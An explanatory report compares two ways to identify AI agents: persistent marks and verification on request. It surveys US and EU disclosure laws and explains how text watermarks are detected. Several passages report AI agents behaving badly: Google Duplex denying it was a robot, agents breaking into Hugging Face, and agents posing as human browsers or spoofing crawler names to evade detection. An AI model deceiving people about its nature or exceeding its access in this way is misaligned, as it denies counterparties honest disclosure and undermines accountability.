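# Identifying AI agents: always visible marks versus verification on demand

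## What does it mean to identify an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as phone calls, posts, purchases or web requests, with little step-by-step human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its provider is the company that builds it or offers it under the company's own name. The counterparty is whoever the agent deals with, such as a person, a website or another agent. Identifying an agent means giving the counterparty, or a later investigator, reliable information about it. Broadly, the agent can either carry a sign of its identity in everything it does or prove something about itself only when a counterparty asks.

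Restaurants are already facing this problem. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that British operators are struggling with automated reservation requests, just as Meta launches its personal agent, Muse, in the UK. *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) describes a call to Bouchon Racine, a French restaurant whose co-owner, Dave Strauss, answers the phone himself. The voice sounded human, but something seemed slightly off, so Strauss asked whether it was a bot. When it replied, "Yes this is an AI booking process," he told it never to call again.

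That reply established one fact. A restaurant in the same position might want to know five:

- whether the caller is an AI at all, which affects how to talk to it and whether to bother
- which provider built it, since the provider can change how it behaves on every later call
- which instance is calling, meaning this particular running copy and not the product in general
- whom it acts for, because that person will eat the meal or fail to turn up
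- what it has authority to do, since a principal may have approved a table for four but not a £200 deposit

The instance is the least familiar item on the list. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) treats it as roughly one user's chat session with a system. Two instances of one product can behave quite differently because their users gave them different instructions, an attacker hijacked one, or one malfunctioned. The paper compares instances to aircraft, where a tail number identifies a single Boeing 747 and leads to that plane's maintenance history. The distinction matters for Strauss's demand because he addressed it to one instance. Another diner's instance of the same product could call the next morning with no record of the conversation, and only the provider or the principal could enforce his refusal.

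Answering one of the five questions rarely answers the others. Chan and colleagues point out that people who know they are dealing with an AI may still not know which one. The access tokens that online services issue identify a user or a device on one service, but do not help to recognise the same agent on another. The registration scheme for agents that Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) drew up after a workshop in August 2026 likewise has separate entries for the provider, the principal and the scope of authorisation, including who granted it. They add that operators can copy agents, split them into versions and merge them, a difficulty that does not arise with human identity papers. A scheme therefore has to work for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds as well as for one that exists for 20 years.

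### When the sign appears, and who can read it

A persistent mark is a sign of identity that accompanies everything an agent does, whether or not anyone asks. Some persistent marks are perceivable labels, which people can see or hear, such as a spoken notice at the start of a call. Others are machine-readable marks, which only software can read, such as a watermark (a hidden pattern in generated text, sound or images), metadata attached to a file, or a signed header on a web request. With on-demand verification, the agent proves something about itself only when a counterparty asks.

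The contrast sounds like a matter of timing, but a second variable runs across it, which is who can make sense of the sign.

| | Anyone can read it | Only particular software or offices can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Always present | A call that opens with "I am an AI assistant" | A watermark in the synthetic voice that only the provider's detector picks up |
| Only on request | A truthful "yes" to "are you a bot?" | A coded token that the restaurant's software checks against a register |

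Some schemes fit more than one category. Anyone on the street can read a licence plate, but only the registry can match the number to a name. Such an identifier is a pseudonym, meaning that it names nobody by itself but can be traced to a name through a registry.

People arguing about agent identity often treat the two variables as one. The worry that strangers will track an agent applies fully to a permanent mark that anyone can read, but much less to one that only a single office can decode. That restricted mark, however, would not have helped Strauss while he was on the phone.

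### The red flag and the shibboleth

The computer scientist Toby Walsh made an early case for the persistent mark in *Turing's Red Flag* (2015). He proposed a law named after Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every motor vehicle. Walsh concedes that the old law restricted vehicles more than safety required, and that the railways profited from it, but he defends the principle that the public has a right to a warning until society has adjusted to a new technology.

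The proposal has a design rule and an announcement rule. Designers should build an autonomous system so that it is "unlikely to be mistaken for anything besides" an autonomous system, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent. California already had a similar design rule for toy guns, which since 2004 have had to be clear or brightly coloured in public so that police do not mistake them for real ones. Walsh meant the announcement rule to cover interactions with machines as well as people. For example, someone who sends a bot to negotiate for a car wants the bot to detect whether it is dealing with a human dealer or the dealer's own bot. For self-driving cars he suggested distinctive plates or a flashing magenta light, plus a broadcast of position and speed to nearby vehicles, which he noted would need safeguards for passengers' privacy. For phone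 calls he imagined a recorded notice and the option to press 1 for a person.

Walsh is worried about deception. An AI might impersonate someone the listener trusts, or people might credit it with abilities it lacks or grow attached to it. He grants that the rule has drawbacks, since a companion robot for an elderly person might do its job better if the person thought it was human. He also expected the objection that 2015 was too early for such a law. He answered that machines fool people long before they can match them (students who played with a robot dog soon attributed feelings to it) and that the first years of a technology are among the most dangerous. Society might well repeal the rule once AI systems became ordinary. Apart from the broadcast by cars, the rule covers only the first of the restaurant's five questions, so a caller could comply fully and Strauss would still not know whom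 to complain to.

Six years later, Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021) proposed instead that an autonomous AI must identify itself as one if any agent, human or otherwise, asks. (A shibboleth is a word whose pronunciation reveals where the speaker comes from.) The paper was written by a group of Stanford linguists, psychologists, computer scientists, a philosopher and a judge. Its main example was Google Duplex, a phone-booking assistant from 2018 that put "um" and "uh" into its speech. When the *New York Times* tested Duplex in 2019, it claimed Irish heritage and denied being a robot.

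The Stanford group therefore considered a spoken answer too weak. It wanted a specific test that could help enforce bot-disclosure laws such as California's. The agent would have to produce, on demand, a cryptographic token that unambiguously marks it as artificial and contains a product identifier. If the agent learns from its surroundings, the token would also contain a fingerprint of its ownership and training history, because such an agent may come to behave in ways its maker did not predict.

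This provides much more information than Walsh's announcement. The product identifier leads to the provider, and the ownership record gives an investigator someone to contact. But the token does not cover what the agent is authorized to do, and the agent's owner may not be the principal for a given call. Because verification happens only on request, a counterparty who does not suspect they are dealing with an agent will not ask for it. A person on a phone call also cannot check a cryptographic token themselves, and the proposal does not specify who or what would do it for them.

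The group left several questions open, and most remain unresolved. Humans might pose as bots to escape blame, and it is unclear how law or technology would stop them from producing tokens fraudulently. A crisis counselling service might work only if callers believe that a human is listening. Some agents perhaps ought to identify themselves before anyone asks, so Walsh's rule would still apply in those cases. The group was unsure what counts as an autonomous agent when a customer service worker types terse prompts and a language model turns them into fluent replies. It was also unsure whether on-demand verification would work on social media, where someone scrolling past a post usually has no way to ask.

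### Signatures and credentials

Several schemes for marks and nearly all schemes for challenges use digital signatures. A signer has two matched keys, which are long strings of digits. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software combines the private key with a message to compute a short code, called the signature, and anyone who has the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If somebody changes even one character of the message, the check fails. Nobody can feasibly compute a signature that passes the check without the private key.

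A credential is a statement about an agent that carries such a signature. An issuer makes and signs the statement, a holder keeps and presents it, and a verifier checks it. Suppose a registry certifies in a credential that whoever controls a certain key may book tables for a registered customer, with deposits of up to £50. The agent is the holder. The restaurant's booking software, as the verifier, checks the registry's signature and then sends the agent a new random number. The agent signs the number with its private key, which matches the key in the credential. Because the number is new, someone who recorded an earlier exchange can't pass the check by replaying it. An agent can attach a signature to every web request or produce one only when challenged.

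Chan and colleagues describe three things a verifier must be sure of, and how an attacker could undermine each. The identity document must arrive as the issuer wrote it, without anyone tampering with it on the way. The named issuer must have written it, or it is a forgery. It must also belong to the agent that presents it, because an attacker can attach a genuine document to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against tampering and signatures against forgery, but preventing the misuse of a genuine document requires some technical binding between the document and that agent's own output.

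Cryptography does not give the verifier a reason to trust the issuer. An issuer can sign a statement that is out of date or wrong. A signature also proves only that someone controlled a key. A thief who copies the key can sign with it, and so can a person who wants to pass for a bot. The Stanford group's worry about fraudulent tokens therefore applies even when the tokens are cryptographically sound.

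### Four tests

The rest of the comparison between marks and challenges uses four tests.

Accountability requires that someone can trace a harm to a responsible party. The test is whether an investigator can start from what the victim saw or logged and reach a person or company that a court can order to pay or to stop. It also matters whose cooperation the investigator needs. Chan and colleagues work through a case in which a user's agent creates sub-agents to make scam calls. The phone company logs each sub-agent's ID with the call, each ID links back to the original agent, and the police follow the links to the user. They acknowledge that the police might find the user anyway through internet addresses, in which case the IDs would mainly save time. Tracing by ID also fails if the scammer picks a provider that issues no IDs, unless the phone company refuses to connect agents without them.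 Hadfield and colleagues worry about harder cases. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, they could eventually be traced to OpenAI, but an operator who hides their involvement, or an agent with no principal, could leave victims with nobody to pursue.

Privacy concerns what counterparties and bystanders learn about the agent and its principal. A privacy check covers both what each of them can read and what they could learn by comparing records. Comparing records raises the issue of linkability, the ability to tell that two actions came from the same agent or principal. An identifier can create this risk even if it contains no name. Chan and colleagues liken the risk to cookies that track people across websites, and note that timestamps and details of an agent's activity may be enough to reveal its user.

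A sign's resistance to spoofing depends on how hard it is to spoof, which means presenting a false or borrowed sign, and how hard it is to evade, which means removing the sign or leaving it off. The two can differ greatly. A good signature is practically impossible to forge, but an agent loses nothing by omitting it if counterparties deal with unsigned agents anyway. An unsigned name is easy to fake. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found that a significant portion of the web requests bearing the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity crawlers did not come from those companies' systems. Weak signs can also hurt innocent people, since an attacker who sends spam under somebody else's ID leaves that person to answer for it.

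Targeted harassment here means abuse, exploitation or exclusion aimed at an agent or its principal because someone has identified it. The test for exposure is to name who could do this using only the sign. Exploitation might mean advertisers recognising a long-running agent and steering it towards their products, a possibility that Chan and colleagues raise. Exclusion can already be measured. HUMAN Security (2026) reported in a monthly bulletin that 21.9% of agent traffic was blocked in August 2026, a record at the time. Some of that blocking presumably stopped fraud. Strauss's refusal is also exclusion, and it disadvantages a diner he never spoke to.

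### How much agent traffic there is

Most web traffic is now automated, but very little of it comes from AI agents in the sense used here. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, reports that Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of the web, attributed 57.5% of webpage requests to bots in June 2026, while the French security firm Thales put the bot share at 53%. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that "agent traffic" has crossed a historic threshold, but their figure covers all non-human traffic, including programs that only copy pages. Such programs make up most of even the AI-driven traffic. In HUMAN Security's data for December 2025, almost all of that traffic came from crawlers that gather training material and scrapers that fetch live information. Agents accounted for just 1.7%, after growing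 7,851% in a year from a tiny base.

*Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) gives the most direct estimate. Among 9.8 million visitors over 30 days to late November, 0.2% were agents browsing for a person and 44% were bots. With the bots removed, agents were about 1 in 300. The data come from only a few dozen customers of Packer's detection service, and sites with a bot problem are the most likely to sign up. Still, the low figure is easier to believe because it runs against the commercial interest of a firm that sells agent detection.

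Agent traffic is growing very fast. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on the sites HUMAN Security protects, it was 2.6 times as high in October 2026 as in September, and about eight times as high as in August. Muse, which Meta had launched in the United States only on September 8, sent 59% of the requests, and more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up. Agents still mostly browse, with 85% of requests going to product and search pages and 1.9% to checkout. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome, another detection firm, measured a rise of only 41.5% over the third quarter. The measured growth evidently depends a good deal on which sites and programs a firm counts.

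All these figures cover only websites, not phone calls like the one to Bouchon Racine. They are probably too low even for the web, because detection systems, as Osmonbekov notes, pick up traffic that declares itself automated or matches a known pattern, and agents that browse the way people do routinely get past them.

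## What do disclosure laws require of AI agents?

Most disclosure laws require someone to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The laws differ in who must do this and, above all, when. Some require a mark on everything an AI system produces, others a notice at the start of a conversation or at intervals during it, and others only a truthful answer when someone asks. California's 2019 law instead punishes deception and treats disclosure as a defence.

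| When disclosure is due | Where the rule applies |
|---|---|
| Always | EU: machine-readable marks on AI-generated audio, images, video and text. Proposed in the US: identity and purpose on each visit to a website |
| At first contact | EU: AI systems that deal directly with people. Utah: high-risk conversations in licensed occupations. Some state laws on companion chatbots |
| At intervals | New York and some other states: companion chatbots. EU: riskier settings |
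| When someone asks | Utah: consumer transactions. EU: on top of the notice at first contact |
| No fixed time | California: disclosure protects a bot's user from liability for deception |

### California and Utah

California's bot law took effect in July 2019. Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, summarise it as a ban on bots that engage in marketing or electioneering without disclosing that they are not human. The statute is narrower. It defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts come entirely or almost entirely from something other than a person. The law applies only if whoever uses the bot intends to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity and to deceive that person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A clear and conspicuous disclosure removes the liability, and platforms and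 hosting companies have no duties under the law.

If the agent that phoned Bouchon Racine had called a restaurant in Los Angeles instead, the law probably would not have applied, because it covers accounts on websites and apps. Hiding that the customer's side is an AI while booking through web chat would probably be lawful too, because a violation also requires some deception about the content, and the diner really did want a table. The law also doesn't cover accounts that a person and an agent run together if the person writes a fair share of the posts.

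Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 comes closest to the Stanford group's rule that an AI must identify itself when asked. A business that uses generative AI to talk to consumers must disclose this if a consumer asks. Under a 2025 amendment, the consumer must clearly and unambiguously ask whether they are dealing with a human, so "who is this?" may not count. The 2024 act also required licensed occupations such as medicine to disclose AI prominently without being asked. The amendment limited that requirement to high-risk interactions, a category that centres on sensitive data, such as health or financial records, and on personal advice about significant decisions.

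The amendment also shields a business from enforcement if its AI discloses what it is at the outset and throughout the conversation. This gives businesses in Utah a reason to use a perceivable label even where the law requires only an answer. That answer can be a plain "yes", without the cryptographic proof that the Stanford group wanted. However, the duty falls on sellers, and an agent that phones a shop for a customer is acting for the buyer. A restaurateur in Salt Lake City who asked such an agent whether it was an AI, as clearly as Strauss did, would probably have no right under this law to a truthful answer.

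### Companion chatbots

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which are products that hold continuing and often personal conversations with a user. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

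All twelve require providers to disclose clearly and conspicuously that the user is talking to an AI, but the timing varies. Some states require a notice at the start, and others require repeated or persistent notices during long conversations. New York, for example, requires one at the start and another at least every three hours. Several states have stricter rules for minors, and California requires three-hour reminders only for them. Washington has the strictest rule on what a chatbot may claim. Providers there must prevent it from expressly presenting itself as human to any user, while several other states require this only for minors.

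These laws will cover few of the agents that make bookings or purchases. Most of the statutes cover only chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Five states (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) more broadly cover any bot that simulates human conversation, but every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots used for business or other narrow purposes. The laws also protect the user, who chose the product and probably knows what it is. Most of them don't require notice to a stranger who answers a call from an agent, even though that person knows much less about what is calling.

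A wider federal requirement is still only a proposal. In June 2026, three senators introduced a bill that would require labels on AI-made content and disclosure by chatbots, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (2026).

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people, including strangers who answer a phone call, so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Article 50(2) requires providers to put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text. The European Commission set out its reading of both duties on 20 July 2026 in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice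 of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission reads Article 50(1) as covering agents that can exchange information with people directly, whoever starts the conversation. Its examples include agents that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate contracts and buy things. The Stanford group was puzzled by the case of a customer service worker who uses AI to write replies. The Commission says no notice is due if the worker properly reviews and sends them, but a company cannot avoid the duty just because a human could have stepped in.

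Under point 31 of the guidelines, AI agents must disclose both their artificial nature and "the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission reasons that people need to know where an interaction comes from, who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for the consequences. A provider often cannot predict whether its agent will talk to people. In that case, it should build and instruct the agent to disclose itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The agent should also identify itself to its principal at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back.

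The duty to name the principal is the guidelines' most far-reaching requirement for agents, and meeting it would answer the restaurant's fourth question from the previous section. It is vulnerable to legal challenge, though, because Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. A provider could argue that the Commission has added a duty that the legislature never enacted. Point 31 also doesn't say whether the agent must give a real name or may use a pseudonym. This hardly matters for a dinner reservation, since the restaurant takes a name anyway, but someone who has an agent ask several clinics the price of a particular test may not want to be identified.

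Providers can choose the form of the notice, but it has to be perceivable. The Commission suggests a spoken statement at the start of a call, an AI label at the top of an email, or a greeting in which a chatbot says what it is. It rejects several cheaper methods when a provider uses them alone:

- a line in the terms and conditions
- a watermark or metadata that the person cannot perceive during the interaction
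- a vague word such as "assistant", or a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs"
- a general notice that a website's services use AI
- a distinctive tone on a phone call

Agents may also disclose their identity through credentials, "to the extent feasible in a verifiable manner" (point 36). The Commission's example is the EU Digital Identity Wallet, an app that stores signed statements about its holder. Such a wallet could hold statements about an agent's identity and what it has authority to do, which was the restaurant's fifth question. Credentials are optional, so an agent that announces its principal's name without proof also complies.

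One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including financial advice, long emotional conversations and cases where people need to keep control over an agent's actions. Even if it gave notice earlier, the system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about this (point 40). EU law therefore combines Walsh's announcement with a weak form of the Stanford group's answer on request. An agent phoning a restaurant in Lyon would have to identify itself as an AI even if the owner suspected nothing.

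Providers need not give notice in two cases. The first is when a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission wants this exception to cover only cases with almost no doubt, such as a coding assistant for professional developers or a character in a single-player video game. A robot pet that closely resembles a real animal does not qualify. The second exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an AI undercover agent, but not a police chatbot that takes reports from the public.

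Article 50 places the disclosure duty on the provider, including a provider outside the EU if people in the EU use its system's output. Releasing the system as open source does not remove the duty. A private person who sends an agent to book dinner has no duty of their own under the article.

### Do an agent's actions need a mark?

Much of what agents do involves no conversation. An agent that compares prices on ten websites and fills in an order form may never deal with a person, in which case Article 50(1) does not apply. Whether Article 50(2) applies depends on what counts as an output that needs a mark.

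Alan Chan, who led the earlier work on IDs for AI systems, argued in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50 of the EU AI Act* (November 2025) that the Act's marking requirement covers agents' actions. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic content to mark "the outputs of the AI system". The Act's definition of an AI system includes "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments" among its examples of outputs, and a purchase is such a decision, since it moves money and sends a parcel. The examples are introduced by "such as", so the list is not exhaustive, and a natural reading would cover anything that a system works out how to generate from its input. Chan acknowledges that this reading also includes things nobody would want to mark, such as the probabilities a language model computes for each next word. Another argument is that agents often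 express their actions as text, and Article 50(2) expressly covers synthetic text.

Chan also argues from the law's purpose. If agents like and share political posts, people may mistake the activity for human opinion and adjust their views or investments in response. A mark would let a platform count or filter such activity. It could include the provider's identifier and a pseudonymous tag for the user, so that the platform could report abuse and the provider could stop that user. Adding the mark might take only a line such as "AI_generated: True" in a web request. Chan thinks the Act also requires a way to verify who wrote that line and whether anyone changed it, which digital signatures can provide.

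The Commission came to the opposite conclusion eight months later. It reasoned that the marking duty exists to help people tell AI-generated content from other content, so it doesn't cover material that nobody is meant to perceive. This exempts web requests and browser actions (point 63), messages between agents that no person is exposed to (point 68), source code, and an agent's intermediate reasoning. An email the agent writes or a voice it produces does need a mark.

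The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the provision better in most cases, since a program that fetches a weather forecast deceives no one. It is harder to defend in Chan's own example, a like, which is technically a browser action but adds to a count that people see and draw conclusions from. The guidelines do list AI bots on social networks among the systems that Article 50(1) covers, but a notice given in conversation doesn't reach someone who sees only the count. A court could still side with Chan on this point.

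Chan acknowledges that a bare mark would achieve little. Anyone who controls the request can delete the mark, and a platform that receives it may not show it to users. Watermarks are no substitute, because web requests are short and must follow an exact format. Once most online activity comes from AI, the mark will also provide little information, and people will want to know whose agent it is. Chan argues that marks could still become useful if enough recipients refused to deal with agents that lack them, much as browsers came to expect encrypted connections once websites could easily obtain the necessary certificates.

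For now, an agent in the EU may be required to tell a receptionist whom it represents but not required to tell a website anything. Agents still mostly browse, so the law does not require marking for most of what they do on the web.

### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

American publishers want a rule for the traffic that Article 50 leaves out. The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (H.R. 9915), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require bots to identify themselves to websites. The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, wrote the bill, according to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets 'Bad Bots' That Scrape Websites Without Permission*.

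It defines a bot very broadly, as "software that retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes, or otherwise accesses a website". The definition expressly includes AI agents, but also any "client" or "user agent", and both terms technically cover an ordinary web browser. A stealth bot is one that does not disclose its identity and purpose beforehand. To disclose them, a bot has to give a valid and accurate user-agent string, which is the line in a web request that names the program, and state what it will do with the page, such as index it for search or train an AI model on it.

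The bill would prohibit using a stealth bot in a way that is reasonably likely to "damage, impair, or burden" a site's technical or commercial operation, though being a stealth bot would not be illegal in itself. It would also prohibit intentionally disguising a bot as a human user "in connection with a generative AI model or service", even if no harm results. Each violation could cost up to $53,000. Both the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and state attorneys general could sue.

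Even a bot that fully complied with the bill would tell a website its name and purpose, but not whom it acts for or the limits of its authority. The bill does not require a signature, so a bot could still use the name of a well-known crawler. A penalty may deter companies with a reputation and a US address from lying, but the website still could not check a name from the string alone.

The bill has not become law. Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. That referral was still the last recorded action two months later, according to Brown's *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (2026). Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced a Senate version on 18 November with the support of 131 organisations, according to the News/Media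 Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026). Both versions will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January 2027, but their sponsors can reintroduce them.

Critics worry most about people who have good reasons to browse without identifying themselves. Brown, a technology lawyer, gives the example of a researcher who sends automated requests from different places to check whether a shop charges some customers more. If the researcher had to disclose the study in every request, the shop could change its prices in response and make the result worthless. Journalists, security researchers and lawyers who gather evidence have similar needs. Brown also acknowledges that publishers whose sites receive millions of requests may be unable to tell a search engine from a company that resells data.

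Some of the bill's prohibitions threaten such work more than others. A few hundred price checks are unlikely to burden a large shop's servers, although "commercial operation" is vague enough to invite a lawsuit. The ban on disguise is a greater threat. A reporter who tells an AI agent to browse like an ordinary shopper intentionally hides a bot's nature in connection with a generative AI service, and the House text has no exception for research or journalism.

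The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the bill altogether. Daly and Noble (2026), in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn't Target Bad Bots*, accept that aggressive crawlers slow websites down and sometimes take them offline. But EFF argues that anonymity doesn't cause this problem, and that mandatory identification would let publishers shut out researchers, dissidents and anyone who has not paid for a licence. The objection is strong when the complaint is about overload, because a site can limit the rate of requests without knowing who sends them. It is weaker when a publisher wants to know what will happen to its articles, because the publisher can't learn that by limiting requests.

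### Can a bot label unmask people?

The best-known constitutional objection is that enforcing a bot-labelling law could expose people who post anonymously, even though the label itself names nobody. Lamo and Calo argue that to punish unlabelled bots, somebody first has to decide which unlabelled accounts are bots, and some of the accused will be anonymous people. They have to prove that they are human, and may have to reveal their identity to do so. Calo made the same point about California's bill while it was pending. Stanford CIS's *How Bots Could Hack Your Health* reproduces his remark that someone might have to come forward and claim the account, at the expense of their right to remain anonymous.

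This argument has a legal basis only if the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, covers what bots say. Lamo and Calo think it does. The Supreme Court has held that the basic principles of free speech do not change with the medium, and it has applied them to the internet and to violent video games. In 2010 it refused to add a category to the short list of unprotected speech. If the amendment does cover bot speech, a disclosure law would have to fit its purpose. Lamo and Calo consider a rule for all bots a poor fit for preventing commercial and political deception, because it would also apply to art and research.

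In one of their examples, the political scientist Kevin Munger created Twitter bots that posed as Black or white men, with different numbers of followers, and had them rebuke users who had sent harassing tweets containing a racial slur. The rebukes reduced use of the slur most when they came from apparent white men with many followers. A mandatory label would have ruined the experiment because the bots had to look human.

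They add that labels make censorship easier, since a platform or a foreign government can use them to block a whole category of speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* argues that labelling laws will not help platforms find malicious bots any faster, because the bots will still be technically difficult to identify.

One reply to constitutional objections is to draft disclosure laws narrowly, and Lamo and Calo themselves recommend that legislators proceed piecemeal. The final version of California's law applies only where someone intends to deceive people to influence a sale or a vote, and it does not require platforms to look for bots. The Constitution also protects commercial advertising less than political speech. A company that uses an agent to sell insurance by phone has little claim to anonymity anyway.

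Article 50(1) places the duty on providers, which answers more of the objection. A regulator can buy the product, talk to it and check whether it discloses that it is an AI. Nobody has to investigate individual accounts, so no anonymous person has to prove anything. Chan suggests this kind of government testing for marks on actions. But testing products does not catch people who modify an open model and run it themselves. To find them, an authority would have to investigate suspicious accounts, which would raise the original objection again. A later section examines whether anonymous credentials could let people prove that they are human without giving a name.

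Lamo and Calo had in mind bots that start conversations, and they left out programs that scrape websites or buy tickets. A New York bill has since raised the same problem for browsing. It would require web crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose, and would let media outlets obtain subpoenas to find out who is behind unidentified traffic. Eighteen civil society groups, including EFF, wrote to Governor Kathy Hochul to oppose the bill because an outlet would not have to show any misconduct or injury first. The bill provides for unmasking directly, rather than as a side effect of enforcement. The unidentified traffic might come from an AI company's crawler or from one person's agent reading the news.

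### Fines and enforcement so far

Article 50 has the heaviest penalties of the laws in force. Companies that breach it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. National market surveillance authorities enforce it, together with the Commission's AI Office, which handles systems whose provider also built the underlying model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, so a restaurant owner could report an agent that did not announce itself. Utah's fines are at most $2,500 per violation.

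Most of these rules are too new to have much of a record. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to begin marking their output. Nine of the twelve companion-chatbot laws have not taken effect. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado's attorney general published proposed rules for that state's law only in August 2026. California's bot law has been in force for more than seven years without producing a prominent case, perhaps because a prosecutor has to prove an intent to mislead about both the bot and the message.

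Enforcement has relied more on older laws than on disclosure laws. Lamo and Calo note that by 2019 the FTC had won several lawsuits against companies with predatory robocall practices. Those cases did not depend on a bot label. Website owners can also sue. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, under computer-fraud law, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent entered customers' Amazon accounts while posing as an ordinary browser.

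## Can a watermark identify an agent?

A watermark can show that a particular provider's model probably wrote a piece of text, but not which agent sent the text or whom the agent was acting for. Most agent actions can't carry a watermark at all. Providers are nevertheless adding watermarks to most of what their models write, because EU law requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and plain text can't carry metadata.

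### How a detector finds the mark

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The best-known watermark, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, works in three steps:

1. Software combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a favoured part and the rest. The split looks random and depends on what the previous token was.
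2. The software slightly raises the probabilities of the favoured tokens before the model draws one. If several words would do equally well, a favoured one is now more likely to come up. If only one word fits, the model still picks that word.
3. Later, a detector that holds the key recreates the split at every position in the text and counts the favoured tokens.

A writer without the key uses favoured tokens only by chance. If the favoured part makes up a share γ of the vocabulary and the text has T tokens, chance predicts γT favoured tokens. The detector compares its actual count, G, with that prediction:

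z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count typically varies by chance. Suppose γ is 0.25 and an email has 200 tokens. Unmarked text of that length would contain 50 favoured tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector counts 80, z is about 4.9, a score that unmarked text would reach less than once in 100,000 times.

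A 25-token message with the same proportion of favoured tokens contains 10 of them, compared with the 6.25 expected by chance. Its z is only about 1.7, and unmarked text of that length would contain 10 or more favoured tokens about 7% of the time. A detector that requires a z of 4, a threshold researchers often use, would detect the watermark in the email but miss it in the message. With 40% favoured tokens, a text needs about 134 tokens to reach that threshold.

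The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which providers can sign to show that they comply with the marking duty, has a similar cut-off. According to the law firm Freshfields, the final version requires a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens and exempts very short text. The arithmetic above would justify such a limit, but *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports a different reason from Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting. In her view, watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. The article also reports that the drafters discussed the 200-token threshold (roughly 150 words) with major providers. A booking request or a question to a seller is usually much shorter than that.

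Newer watermarks avoid favouring any part of the vocabulary. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company's method changes only the source of the randomness. If "overcast" and "grey" would both fit, an ordinary model chooses between them using a random number. A watermarked model derives that number from the key and the previous few words. Both words remain as likely as before, but someone with the key can check whether a long series of choices matches it. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look random, but anyone who knows pi can recognise the game afterwards.

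### What AI companies mark in late 2026

Anthropic published that explanation on 14 August 2026, twelve days after Article 50 began to apply. Its watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in 2024 and Google uses in Gemini. Google found no significant difference between users' ratings of marked and unmarked Gemini answers. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists all current Claude models as covered, including when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The marking applies worldwide because Anthropic does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. Users see no label and cannot turn the watermark off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

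A positive result means only that Claude was probably involved in the text at some point. Neither the watermark nor its key contains anything that could identify a person, an organisation or a chat. The result therefore gives a probable answer to only the first two of the restaurant's five questions, whether an AI was involved and which provider built it. It doesn't establish that an agent was involved, because an email that someone drafts with Claude and sends herself carries the same kind of watermark as one that an agent writes and sends on its own.

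Nobody can use the mark to link two emails to one user, which is good for privacy but makes the mark much less useful for accountability. An investigator can trace a marked scam email to Anthropic, but Anthropic would have to find the customer by some other means, such as its own records.

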